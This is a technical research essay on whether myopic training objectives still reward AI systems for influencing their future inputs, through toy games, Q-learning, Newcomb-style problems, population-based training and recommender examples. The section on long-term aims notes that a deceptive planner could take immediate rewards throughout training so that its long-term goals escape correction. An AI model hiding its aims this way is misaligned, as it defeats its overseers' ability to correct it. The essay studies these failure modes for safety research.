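The sign of the later effect doesn't change the myopic gradient either. Pressing the button in *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a reward of 1 now and −10 later, so the myopic gradient is +1 and the total derivative is −9. A plain myopic learner therefore learns to press the button, which greatly reduces its later rewards.

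In some environments, though, the choices that do well now also tend to improve later results. Suppose a recommender shows inflammatory stories a fraction *q* of the time and readers click on calm stories half the time. Readers acquire a taste for what they see, so they click on an inflammatory story with probability 0.4 + 0.3*q*, where *q* is the previous day's fraction. A myopic learner shows more inflammatory stories whenever this probability is above 0.5, which happens when *q* is above one-third.

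If the recommender starts with an even mix, readers click on 55% of the inflammatory stories. Training raises *q*, which strengthens readers' taste for these stories, until the recommender shows only inflammatory stories and the click rate reaches 70%. But if it starts at *q* = 0.2, readers click on only 46% of the inflammatory stories. Training then lowers *q* to zero and the click rate settles at 50%, although changing the readers' tastes would have brought it to 70%. An observer who saw only the first case might think that the recommender had changed its readers' tastes in order to get more clicks later.

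Now suppose that readers get bored with inflammatory stories, and click on them with probability 0.7 − 0.4*q*. The same learner keeps adding them until *q* reaches 0.5, where both kinds of story get clicks half the time. The overall click rate would be highest, at 52.5%, if it stopped at *q* = 0.25, but a myopic update doesn't account for how each extra inflammatory story reduces clicks the next day. The learner changes its readers in both environments, and whether this raises the click rate depends on how they respond.

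### When the weights stay put

Influence could also persist without similarity between steps. A learner might change its inputs so that later updates become small. Its weights would then tend to stay about the same, even though no update had rewarded changing the inputs.

The game contains a mild version of this effect. Two cooperations in a row earn a reward of zero, so REINFORCE makes no change. If *p* is 0.9, this happens on 81% of steps. But when the agent defects after cooperating, it earns ½ and defection becomes more likely. The average change in θ is −0.045, the same as when *p* is 0.1, so the many steps without an update don't prevent the drift towards defection.

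Making the data less noisy is not enough to keep the weights fixed permanently, because that requires every update to be zero. Suppose a learner has a single guess, a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, and the outcomes vary randomly around zero with a variance of 1. The guess then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and is above 0.5 roughly 1.5% of the time. If a guess above 0.5 made the next outcome exactly zero, the next update would still pull the guess back towards zero.

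Suppose instead that a guess above 0.5 makes the next outcome match whatever the learner guesses next, as when readers come to want what a recommender predicts. Random noise will eventually push two guesses in a row above 0.5. From then on, every guess is correct, every gradient is zero and the weight never changes. The learner then controls its own data, even though training used only direct terms and pulled the guess towards zero until noise pushed it above 0.5.

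This is an exception to the idea that influence appears only by coincidence, because training favours one region of the weights in the long run. It favours that region because updates there are small, though performance there may be poor. If each guess above 0.5 also added a fixed penalty of 10 to the next step's loss, the learner would still get stuck guessing above 0.5. The penalty doesn't depend on the next guess, so it contributes no gradient, and the learner would never stop incurring it.

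With squared error, the loss and gradient are both zero when the outcome always matches the guess, so without the penalty this effect would look like a preference for predictable inputs. Krueger and colleagues define a revealed incentive by what a learner would come to do, so the incentive might count as revealed here. A failed test alone therefore doesn't show that the updates rewarded influence.

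It is unclear how common such traps are in practice. They occur only if the outcome follows the learner's output closely enough to cancel the error and other training data doesn't move the same weights. In a large model with shared weights, updates from unrelated inputs would keep changing the guess, so the stable region would have to withstand them.

### What full credit adds

A learner that receives full credit for later rewards does have a gradient that favours useful influence over later inputs. The absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how the credits from separate decisions combine when one policy makes all the decisions.

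A driver comes to two junctions that look identical and can't remember at either one whether they have already passed the other. *Absentminded driver* assigns a payoff of 0 to leaving at the first junction, 4 to leaving at the second, and 1 to continuing past both. The driver can't plan to continue at the first and leave at the second, so the best plan is to continue with some fixed probability *p* at each junction. A policy with shared weights and no memory has the same limitation when its inputs are identical.

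To separate the two decisions, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of continuing at the first and second junctions. The expected payoff is

$$V = p_1\big(4(1-p_2) + p_2\big) = p_1(4 - 3p_2)$$

The derivative of the expected payoff is 4 − 3*p*₂ with respect to the first probability of continuing and −3*p*₁ with respect to the second. When both probabilities equal *p*, the derivatives add up to 4 − 6*p*, which is also the derivative of the whole plan's expected payoff, 4*p* − 3*p*². The sum is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3. At that point, the derivative is 2 for the first junction, which favours continuing, and −2 for the second, which favours leaving equally strongly.

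A myopic learner would lose the first of these pulls, because neither action at the first junction has an immediate reward. The payoffs of 4 and 1 both come at the second. The only direct term is −3*p*, which always favours leaving, so the learner moves towards *p* = 0 and a payoff of 0. As *p* falls, the driver reaches the second junction less often and the pull weakens, but nothing pushes *p* back up. Through transfer, the driver learns to leave at the first junction because leaving has the higher payoff at the second.

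Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a general version of this sum, restating earlier results. They study a player who can't tell some decisions apart, which includes an AI system whose copies run in many places without sharing information. For each action *a*, the derivative of the whole plan's value is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \pi(a)} = (\text{expected number of visits}) \times (\text{average value of taking } a \text{ on this visit only})$$

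In the second factor, the player follows the old plan on every other visit. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice this way because choosing differently now doesn't cause the player to choose differently elsewhere. The average weights each possible position by how often the player visits it.

With *p* = 2/3, the driver visits the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. A driver at an unidentified junction should therefore believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first:

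| | At the first junction | At the second junction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3/5 | 2/5 | |
| Value of continuing now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Value of leaving now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The two actions are worth the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Making each decision locally, with full credit, is consistent with the best overall plan, even though the driver holds the other decision fixed each time.

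The agreement requires both the right beliefs and the right assumption about other visits. Suppose the driver keeps the probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 but assumes that a new value of *p* will also apply at any later junction. Changing *p* to 1/3 then appears to raise the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, but a plan with *p* = 1/3 has an expected payoff of only 1 at the start of the trip. The calculation counts the second junction twice, once as a place the driver may already be and again as a result of continuing from the first.

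Full credit doesn't guarantee the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the gradient offers no first-order improvement to a plan exactly when no change on a single visit would increase the reward. In one of their games, a player gets a reward of 5 for choosing L at one decision, then R at another that looks the same, and then a separate action, X. A player who always chooses a third action, C, gets nothing. Changing the choice on a single visit doesn't help, and the gradient is zero because it adds up the effects of such separate changes. Yet choosing L and R with equal probability would give an average reward of 1.25, since it allows both changes to happen together.

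### Would training remove long-term aims?

The calculations so far concern simple policies. A large model could contain something more like a planner, with weights that affect how much its decisions depend on predicted future outcomes. Alignment researchers have disagreed in online discussions about whether myopic training would remove that dependence.

One side argues that a myopic gradient should train away concern for later episodes. A model with that concern will sometimes give up performance on the current episode, which raises its current loss. Its weights probably include something like a planning horizon or an internal discount rate, and shortening the horizon would lower the loss. A far-sighted model is then not at a local optimum, where every small change makes the loss worse, so gradient descent should keep making it more myopic.

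The same argument applies to a model that cooperates in the game because it expects its past self to have made the same choice. Its previous action has already happened, and defecting now would earn ½ more, so the myopic gradient weakens whatever reasoning led it to cooperate.

The other side replies that a model may learn general long-term aims that the myopic loss fails to penalise. Ordinary reinforcement learning discounts rewards within an episode and ignores rewards after it ends. A model trained this way may learn a simple rule for valuing the future and keep applying it after the episode, because the boundary has no special meaning in the world. An aim with no time limit may also be simpler to represent than one that ends with the episode, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

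The first side answers that the designer could also set the discount factor to zero within episodes, or use supervised learning, where later steps don't count toward a prediction's score. This removes the most direct source of long-term aims, but such aims might still have the advantage of being simpler. The outcome then depends largely on how often a long-term aim worsens the model's performance during training.

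The game shows how limited that pressure can be. Suppose a planner values the next step's reward at *d* times the present one. Cooperating is worth −½ + *d* to it, so it cooperates only if *d* is above ½, and myopic training penalises it for cooperating. Once *d* falls to 0.4, the planner defects every time and earns the same immediate rewards as one with *d* = 0, so training in this game no longer lowers *d*. If the planner later meets a choice that reduces its present reward by ½ and adds 2 to the next, it will value that choice at −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 and accept. A planner that chose with some randomness would remain under pressure to reduce *d*, but the pressure would fade as cooperation became rare.

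Training on choices with larger delayed rewards would push *d* lower. If the designer added an option to give up ½ now for 100 later, the myopic loss would penalise any planner with *d* above 0.005. But a deceptive planner could avoid this penalty by taking the immediate rewards throughout training. Its myopic loss would then be as low as that of a planner that doesn't value later rewards, so the gradient would not remove its long-term aims.

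## How can an action get credit for what earlier actions did?

In the game against one's past self, a myopic policy gradient learns to defect because, with the weights fixed, the present action is independent of the last one. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also ignores future rewards, but it estimates each action's value from rewards across the learner's whole history. If the learner took most of its cooperative actions during periods of regular cooperation, the rewards for those actions include the benefits of earlier cooperation, which Q-learning credits to the present action.

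### One average for each action

Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of the value of each action *a*. Whenever the learner takes that action, it moves the estimate towards the latest result:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)\right]$$

*r* is the reward and α is the learning rate. At γ = 0, the term for future rewards disappears. If α is also 1 divided by the number of times the learner has taken the action, *Q*(*a*) is the average of the rewards that followed that action. Krueger and colleagues used this version.

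The learner usually takes the action with the higher average, but on a fraction ε of steps it picks at random, so that it keeps learning about both. This rule is called ε-greedy. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner takes the higher-average action 95% of the time, because half of the random picks also select it.

Each step of the game subtracts ½ from the reward. Cooperating subtracts another ½ but adds 1 to the next step's reward. The averages below are calculated from these rules, not measured in experiments. While the learner prefers cooperation, it cooperated at the previous step 95% of the time, so cooperating earns 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 on average and defecting earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. While it prefers defection, it cooperated at the previous step only 5% of the time, so both averages are 0.9 lower.

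| | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| While the learner prefers cooperation | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| While the learner prefers defection | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both periods pooled, equal lengths | −0.095 | −0.405 |

Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating in either period, yet cooperating has the higher average across both periods combined. If the periods are equally long, 95% of the cooperations come from the high-reward period and 95% of the defections come from the low-reward period. This is Simpson's paradox, where a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

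The reversal can happen only if the learner's preference has changed at some point. Under a single fixed policy, random exploration makes each action independent of the last, so the averages would differ by exactly ½ in favour of defecting.

### Correlation in place of a discount factor

The gap between the two averages has a simple form. Let *c* be the probability that a cooperation follows another cooperation, minus the probability that a defection follows a cooperation. Then

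$$Q(\text{cooperate}) - Q(\text{defect}) = -\tfrac{1}{2} + c$$

The correlation *c* takes the place of γ in the credit that an ordinary learner gives each cooperation, so it acts as a discount factor even though the designer set γ to zero. In the pooled example, *c* is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81, so the learner compares the actions as if the next reward counted 81% as much as the present one.

The same applies to the button that gives +1 now and −10 in the next round. The average for pressing minus the average for refraining is 1 − 10*c*, so a learner with *c* above 0.1 would come to prefer refraining. An agent that reasons about its predecessors can reach the same conclusion, but the Q-learner has no model of them and only compares two averages.

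Transfer between steps can raise or lower later rewards because the update doesn't include the later effect, whereas here the average does. If the learner tends to repeat its actions, *c* is positive, and the averages favour actions that improve the learner's later inputs. This is a much more serious problem than transfer for a designer who relies on a myopic objective.

### Why cooperation can last

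The pooled averages depend on how much of its history the learner has spent preferring each action:

| Share of time preferring cooperation | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.500 | −0.448 |
| 20% | −0.207 | −0.438 |
| 90% | −0.055 | −0.161 |
| 95% | −0.052 | 0.000 |

The averages are equal when the share of cooperation is about 6% or 94%. Between these points cooperating has the higher average, so the learner cooperates and the share rises. Above 94%, the occasional defections have earned ½ so often that defecting has the higher average, and the learner starts to defect. Its first defection follows a cooperation and earns ½, but the next ones mostly earn −½ and soon lower the average for defecting. The average for cooperating hardly changes in the meantime, because the learner rarely cooperates, so the learner returns to cooperation.

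When the share of cooperation is below 6%, defecting looks better and the share keeps falling. A learner that starts out defecting therefore tends to keep defecting, because almost every time it tries cooperating, it does so after a defection and earns −1.

Krueger and colleagues found both outcomes. In 10 of 30 runs with ε = 0.1, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time, and its values for cooperating and defecting were both close to −0.07. In the other 20, it always defected, and the values were about −0.92 and −0.45, close to the calculated −0.95 and −0.45.

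We can also check the cooperative runs against the game's rules. When the two averages are equal, both must equal the learner's overall average reward, which is ½*p* − ½ if it cooperates a fraction *p* of the time. A value of −0.07 implies *p* is 0.86. In the three cooperative runs among the first five, the rate stayed around 80–90%. The calculation with long periods gives a slightly higher rate, 89%, perhaps because the real periods of defection were short.

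### How much the experiment shows

The experimenters set up the cooperative runs to favor cooperation at the start. They gave each learner one invented memory, in which it had defected after a defection and earned −½. They also set the learner's initial "last action" to cooperation, which would otherwise happen half the time. If the learner then cooperated first, it earned 0, which was better than the −½ recorded for defecting. Without a start of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting.

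We therefore can't infer much from the one-in-three failure rate about how often an ordinary myopic Q-learner would cooperate. The experiment does show that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. A deployed system might start with something like the invented memory, for example if its first estimates come from an older system's records, but the experiment didn't test this.

Most runs lasted 3,000 steps. The experimenters extended some to 50,000 and the cooperation persisted, though they note that they haven't proved it would last indefinitely. Plain averages make the cooperation hard to disrupt, because each new reward counts for less than the one before. A learner with a constant learning rate gradually forgets old rewards, so chance could more easily move the learner from one pattern to the other.

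### Two learners instead of one

Economists have studied a similar effect between separate learners because they worry that pricing algorithms might keep prices high without any agreement between firms. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analysed two Q-learners that play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and can't see each other's past moves. The learners can fall into cycles in which they cooperate most of the time.

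The cause is again a stale estimate. When one learner starts defecting, the other soon follows, and the estimated value of defecting drops quickly because both now update it at almost every step. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates of its value still reflect the time when the other player cooperated too. Cooperating then looks better, and they return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two sets of estimates spontaneous coupling. They prove that it disappears if the algorithm updates every action's estimate at the same speed. It also disappears if the learners get enough feedback about what the action they didn't take would have earned.

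*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that all deterministic algorithms of a common type learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while for others the result depends on how random they are and can also depend on early events. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm presumably always make the same move, so neither sees what happens when one defects alone.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, give reasons to expect such cooperation to end in games that include the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. Without exploration, two Q-learners can cooperate forever. If they keep exploring, only mutual defection (or its equivalent) survives in the long run, in the limit of rare exploration. Cooperation can take extremely long to end when the discount factor is high, which would explain why simulations keep finding it. They also note that many simulations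 find no lasting cooperation when the discount factor is small.

That last finding is evidence that the problem isn't widespread among myopic learners, which have the smallest possible discount factor. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of a learner that plays against its own past. Two separate learners can come to prefer different actions, whereas the previous action in the one-player game always came from the same learner, usually with the same preference. Xu and Zhao's result also concerns learners whose updates don't shrink over time, while the experiment used plain averages, whose updates do.

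### Three conditions, and how to break them

For a learner to credit its present action with the effects of earlier ones in this way, three things have to be true:

- It can't observe the relevant effect of its earlier actions.
- It keeps the same preference long enough for its present action to be a clue to its earlier ones.
- It pools rewards from periods with different preferences.

The first condition no longer holds if the learner can see its last action. The learner then keeps four average rewards instead of two, one for each entry in the game's reward table. The rules fix each entry, so it doesn't matter which period a reward came from. Defecting earns more after either action, so a learner that has tried both actions after each will always defect.

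A designer can instead correct the pooling by dividing each reward by the probability that the learner would choose that action at the time. This gives rare actions more weight, so each period contributes equally to both averages. With two equally long periods, the corrected averages are −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, which restores the true gap of 0.5. Banchio and Mantegazza's uniform update speeds plausibly work for a similar reason, since they stop the estimate for a rarely chosen action from lagging behind.

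Krueger and colleagues broke the link in another way. They moved learners between copies of the game so that the benefit of a learner's past cooperation went to a different learner. None of these learners came to cooperate most of the time.

### Which current methods are exposed?

Many reinforcement learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they train on repeatedly. The buffer mixes data from many versions of the policy, so using it to estimate the value of each action meets the third condition. A company that uses a spreadsheet to rank stories by their average click rate over the past year does the same thing.

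For example, suppose readers trust a news site more after a month of mostly calm stories, and that their trust makes them click more on everything. The site's records cover equal numbers of calm and inflammatory months, and in each month 95% of stories are of the main type:

| | Click rate for calm stories | Click rate for inflammatory stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly calm months | 30% | 35% |
| Mostly inflammatory months | 10% | 15% |
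| Whole year | 29% | 16% |

Inflammatory stories get more clicks in every month, but a recommender that learns from the yearly averages will choose calm ones. The publisher may like this result, but the recommender has in effect learned to influence its readers' trust, even though its objective scores only the current click. If inflammatory stories instead made readers click more later, the yearly averages would favour them. Recording the readers' trust, or just the main type of story in each month, would remove the error.

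Policy-gradient methods are less prone to this problem when they use fresh data, because they compare actions taken by a single version of the policy. They often subtract a baseline, a learned estimate of the reward to expect in a situation. An out-of-date baseline doesn't cause the problem by itself, because it shifts the scores of all possible actions by the same amount and leaves the average update unchanged. GRPO also compares within one policy, using a group average. The risk returns if a method replaces the observed reward with a learned value for each action and trains that value on old data.

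Whether the first condition holds depends on what the system can see. A language model in a long conversation can read its own earlier replies, like a player who can see the last move. It can't tell how an earlier conversation changed a user's mood unless the user mentions it. A network with many inputs might infer part of the hidden effect from other clues, which would weaken the correlation.

All of this describes where the effect could occur. The Q-learning experiment used a table with two entries, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a large network trained on a varied replay buffer, where unrelated experience would also change the estimates.

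### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually find the million.

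*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor draws its forecast from the agent's policy. If the forecast is one-boxing, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 15. If the forecast is two-boxing, they earn 0 and 5. These are the rewards of the game against one's past self, multiplied by ten and then increased by ten. The forecast replaces the previous action, one-boxing corresponds to cooperation, and two-boxing corresponds to defection.

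A Q-learner with pooled averages behaves somewhat like an evidential agent, since it treats cooperating now as evidence that it cooperated before. But this is evidence only while the policy is still changing. Once the policy has settled, the probability that the learner cooperated on the last step doesn't depend on what it does now.

Bell and colleagues generalise this to learners that estimate the value of each action, such as Q-learners. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward when the learner is following that policy. If a learner's estimates become accurate, its exploration fades, and its policy converges, the final policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise the estimates would show that another action was better, and the learner would move towards it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 each time,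 although always taking one box would earn 10.

The cooperative runs don't contradict this theorem. Those learners never stopped exploring, and the calculation suggests that they kept switching preferences, so their policies did not converge. Bell and colleagues also prove limits on how often a learner can take each action when its policy never settles. If exploration fades and the learner keeps taking several actions, each for a fixed share of the time, then those actions must all earn the same reward when taken constantly. Constant one-boxing earns 10 and constant two-boxing earns 5, so a learner whose exploration fades can't keep mixing the two in fixed shares.

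Their conditions allow a learner that one-boxes almost all the time and returns to two-boxing only briefly. The calculation for the game supports this possibility, since the rate of cooperation at which the averages balance rises from 89% to about 99% when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But a learner might never reach that rate, because it could settle on defection first.

### When learning never settles

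In some environments, a learner of this kind can't settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city he predicts the person will choose. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. An ε-greedy learner always chooses one action more often than the other, so it can't adopt this policy and never converges. A softmax learner makes an action more likely the higher its estimated value. In experiments on a variant of this problem, it reliably found the right mixture, provided that its randomness decreased slowly enough.

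Even softmax learners can fail to converge to a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability, but near that policy the rewards push the learner away from it. They prove that a broad class of learners almost surely never converges to that policy.

They expect this dependence on the policy to be common when AI systems deal with people. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. If the car always drives carefully and people learn this, they may cut in front of it more often, which slows its journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. So the value of driving carefully today depends on how the car usually drives.

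One response is to assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. As Bell and colleagues note, earlier work usually found that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem means one-boxing. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies. It chose the best one at every level of predictor accuracy they tried, but they gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in this problem.

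A designer who wants a myopic agent has the opposite aim. *IID vs Myopia* argues that a definition of myopic behaviour can't rely on a decision theory that would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Under such a theory, the agent's separate decisions could in effect coordinate on a better joint result, and the agent would no longer be myopic. By that standard, two-boxing is correct, and a value learner that converges is safer than one that keeps switching. Bell and colleagues leave open how their results extend to learners with partial observation or imperfect memory.

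## What happens when whole learners are compared and the better ones kept?

In the game against one's past self, a myopic gradient trains the agent to defect because it credits each action only with the reward at its own step. Comparing whole learners gives the opposite result. Suppose one learner cooperates 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Their average rewards are −0.05 and −0.45, so selecting the higher scorer keeps the cooperator. Yet whenever either learner cooperated, it would have earned ½ more at that step by defecting.

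The cooperator scores higher because each learner plays against its own past. The same weights chose the previous action and the present one, so the score already includes the benefit of earlier cooperation. Let *J*(θ) be the average performance of a learner that uses the weights θ at every step. If two learners' weights differ by a small amount δ, their scores differ by about

$$J(\theta+\delta) - J(\theta) \approx \delta\cdot\frac{dJ}{d\theta}$$

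This is the total derivative, which includes the influence terms. Nobody has to calculate the influence terms, or even know that the learners affect their inputs. A stop-gradient inside each learner doesn't remove those terms from the comparison, because the comparison doesn't use the learners' gradients.

### Population-based training

An outer loop is a process that compares learners or training runs and keeps, copies or adjusts the better ones. The ordinary training of each learner is the inner loop. One well-known outer loop is population-based training, the subject of *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, it repeats four steps:

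1. Every learner trains separately for a fixed number of steps, *T*, called the interval.
2. The outer loop scores every learner.
3. It copies the weights and settings of the top 20% over those of the bottom 20%.
4. It randomly perturbs the settings, such as the learning rate, but not the weights.

Population-based training selects the weights themselves many times in one run, whereas many tuning methods choose only settings and so affect the weights indirectly.

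In both toy tests, the score was the learner's reward or negative loss at the last step of the interval. Plain learners had passed these tests, but learners in large populations often failed them, even though every inner learner was still myopic. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

In the game, each learner takes *T* myopic steps towards defection between rounds of copying. The outer loop pushes away from defection, so a shorter interval gives it more chances to undo those steps.

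Krueger and colleagues attribute the effect of population size to outliers. Each learner's single weight starts at a random value from a standard normal distribution, so the most cooperative of ten learners typically starts by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of a thousand about 96%. The inner loop also changes such extreme learners slowly. For a learner that cooperates with probability *p*, the average update is −½*p*(1 − *p*) times the learning rate, so the multiplier is −0.125 at *p* = 0.5 but only −0.019 at *p* = 0.96. A large population therefore probably contains strong cooperators that stay cooperative long enough for the outer loop to copy them. The largest population tested, 1,000 learners, was well above the 20 to 40 that were enough for consistent improvements in the 2017 paper.

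In the prediction test, the outer loop can find a strategy that gradients can't, because only one learner's second guess has to cross the 0.5 threshold by chance. In an earlier example, noise kept a guess above 0.5 about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one learner is above the threshold at a given moment is 14% with ten independent learners and 78% with a hundred.

### Comparing learners after every step

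Population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one step. This is surprising because each score then covers a single reward, so the outer loop doesn't seem to look further ahead than the inner one. Krueger and colleagues explain the result using five agents with no inner training, so the top and bottom 20% are one agent each. All five cooperate and earn 0 until agent 1 switches to defecting. Copying changes an agent's weights but not its record of what it did last.

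| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copy after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, ½ | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 2 | defects, −½ | defects, ½ | cooperate, 0 | 2 over 1 (no change) |
| 3 | defects, −½ | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |

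Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats. The other three rows follow from the same rules, but in them defection dies out. A new defector gains ½ once by exploiting its own earlier cooperation, then falls behind the cooperators. After step 5, all five agents cooperate again.

In this simplified example, one-step comparisons can preserve cooperation but can't establish it. A single cooperator among four defectors immediately earns −1, and copying removes it before it can benefit. With an interval of two steps, the same cooperator would earn 0 on the step that counts, while the defectors would earn −½, so cooperation would spread.

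One-step comparisons can favour cooperation through the same kind of correlation that misled the Q-learner. Copying replaces only a fifth of the population at a time, so an agent that cooperates now probably had similar weights at the previous step and cooperated then too.

To test whether a longer horizon could also cause failures, Krueger and colleagues instead used REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the weights to increase the sum of the last *T* rewards. The agents still learned to cooperate, but only when *T* was greater than 1.

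The game's rules explain why the interval makes this difference. The sum includes the later benefit of every cooperation in the interval except the last one. If the weights stay fixed during the interval, raising the probability of cooperating changes the average reward per step at a rate of

$$\frac{(T-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}T}{T} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{T}$$

At *T* = 1 this is −½, the same as the myopic gradient. It rises to 0 at *T* = 2 and 0.4 at *T* = 10, and approaches the total derivative of ½ as the interval grows. The outer loop therefore behaves as if its discount factor were 1 − 1/*T*, whatever discount factor the learner uses internally.

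### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender chooses a type of article for the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. The choice makes readers of the same type as the visitor more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article. Their interest in its topic always increases a little.

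The recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks by ordinary supervised training. The experimenters ran 20 learners at a time, each on its own copy of the site. They repeated this 20 times with an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners over the least accurate every ten steps, and 20 times without it. The loop did not perturb any settings, so the differences between the two conditions came from copying alone.

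With copying, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to one type of reader after a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it is better at finding articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. At low accuracy, copying was associated with less change in the audience than ordinary training, and with more change only above 60% accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

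The simulation's rules guarantee that the audience will change, so the finding is only that copying increased the change, even though the network and the measure of success stayed the same. Even the comparison at equal accuracy doesn't fully separate influence from skill, because a narrower audience is easier to predict and so raises accuracy by itself. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers, and on the mix changing faster than the readers' interests. They don't show how strongly real readers respond to recommendations, or whether any commercial recommender has learned to exploit that response.

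These learners also did not need to plan, because an outer loop keeps weights that performed well, whatever process produced the behaviour. Alignment researchers disagree about what this selection would favour in a larger model. Some expect it to favour habits that worked in the past, because accurate planning is hard outside simple environments. Others expect it to favour planning, because a planner can change its behaviour before it incurs a loss, while a habit changes only after selection has penalised it.

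### Ordinary practices that compare learners

Many companies compare versions of a model and keep the best, though few run population-based training on their users. Such comparisons can reward a version for influencing its inputs only if it is scored on inputs it helped to produce.

| Practice | Is a candidate scored on inputs it shaped? |
|---|---|
| Tuning settings on live metrics | Yes, if each setting runs long enough to change users |
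| A/B test in which each user keeps one version | Yes, if the test counts later visits |
| A/B test that picks a version at random for each visit | Mostly no, because both versions share the changed users |
| Choosing a checkpoint on a fixed test set | No, except within a task of several steps |
| Retraining on users' latest responses | Not by itself, because nobody compares candidates |
| Evolution strategies on given prompts | Only on the words of its own answer |
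| Evolution strategies on long tasks | Yes, within each task |

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. In the earlier recommender example, readers click on calm stories half the time and on inflammatory ones with probability 0.4 + 0.3*q*, where *q* is the fraction of inflammatory stories they saw the day before. The site shows only calm stories, and the company tests a version that shows only inflammatory ones.

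If a tenth of readers get the new version every day, they click 40% of the time on the first day and 70% of the time after that, so the new version beats the old one's 50% in any test of two days or more. If the company uses the new version for a random tenth of all visits, every reader sees about 10% inflammatory stories and clicks on 43% of them, so the old version wins. A myopic learner that started with calm stories would also have kept showing them. The first test therefore favors changing readers' tastes, even if both versions were trained myopically.

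Tuning a setting on live metrics can do the same if each value runs long enough for users to change, but it selects among far fewer possibilities than population-based training. Choosing the best of eight settings provides at most three bits of information, and the choice can favour influence only if some settings lead to more of it than others.

Retraining on users' responses differs in that the new model fits data that the old model helped to produce, as in Perdomo and colleagues' framework, but training treats those data as fixed. The company adds an outer loop if it then compares several retrained models in live use and discards those with lower engagement.

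Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a fixed set of questions does not reward changing the questions. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, selected models this way. They trained eight copies of a language model in parallel by reinforcement learning, scored each on a fixed validation set, and replaced weak copies with stronger ones. On a set of logic puzzles, eight independent learners that started from poorly chosen settings averaged 41% on the final test. Replacing weak copies with stronger ones raised this to 70%, and perturbing the settings as well raised it to 76%.

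Copying weights mattered on other tasks as well. When Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings and used them to train new models from the start, the new models improved on the original baseline but didn't match the population. Selection can therefore have a large effect on language models, but in these experiments no copy could make its next validation task easier. Some tasks involved using email, calendars and other applications over several turns, so a model's early actions affected its later inputs within the same task. The inner loop already favored using that influence, because it rewarded the model for completing the task.

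### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies train a model entirely by comparison. They add random noise to its weights to create a population of slightly different candidates, score each one, and move the original weights towards the noise that led to high scores:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

*N* is the number of candidates, εₙ is the noise added to candidate *n*, *Zₙ* is how many standard deviations its score is above or below the population's average, and α controls the size of the update.

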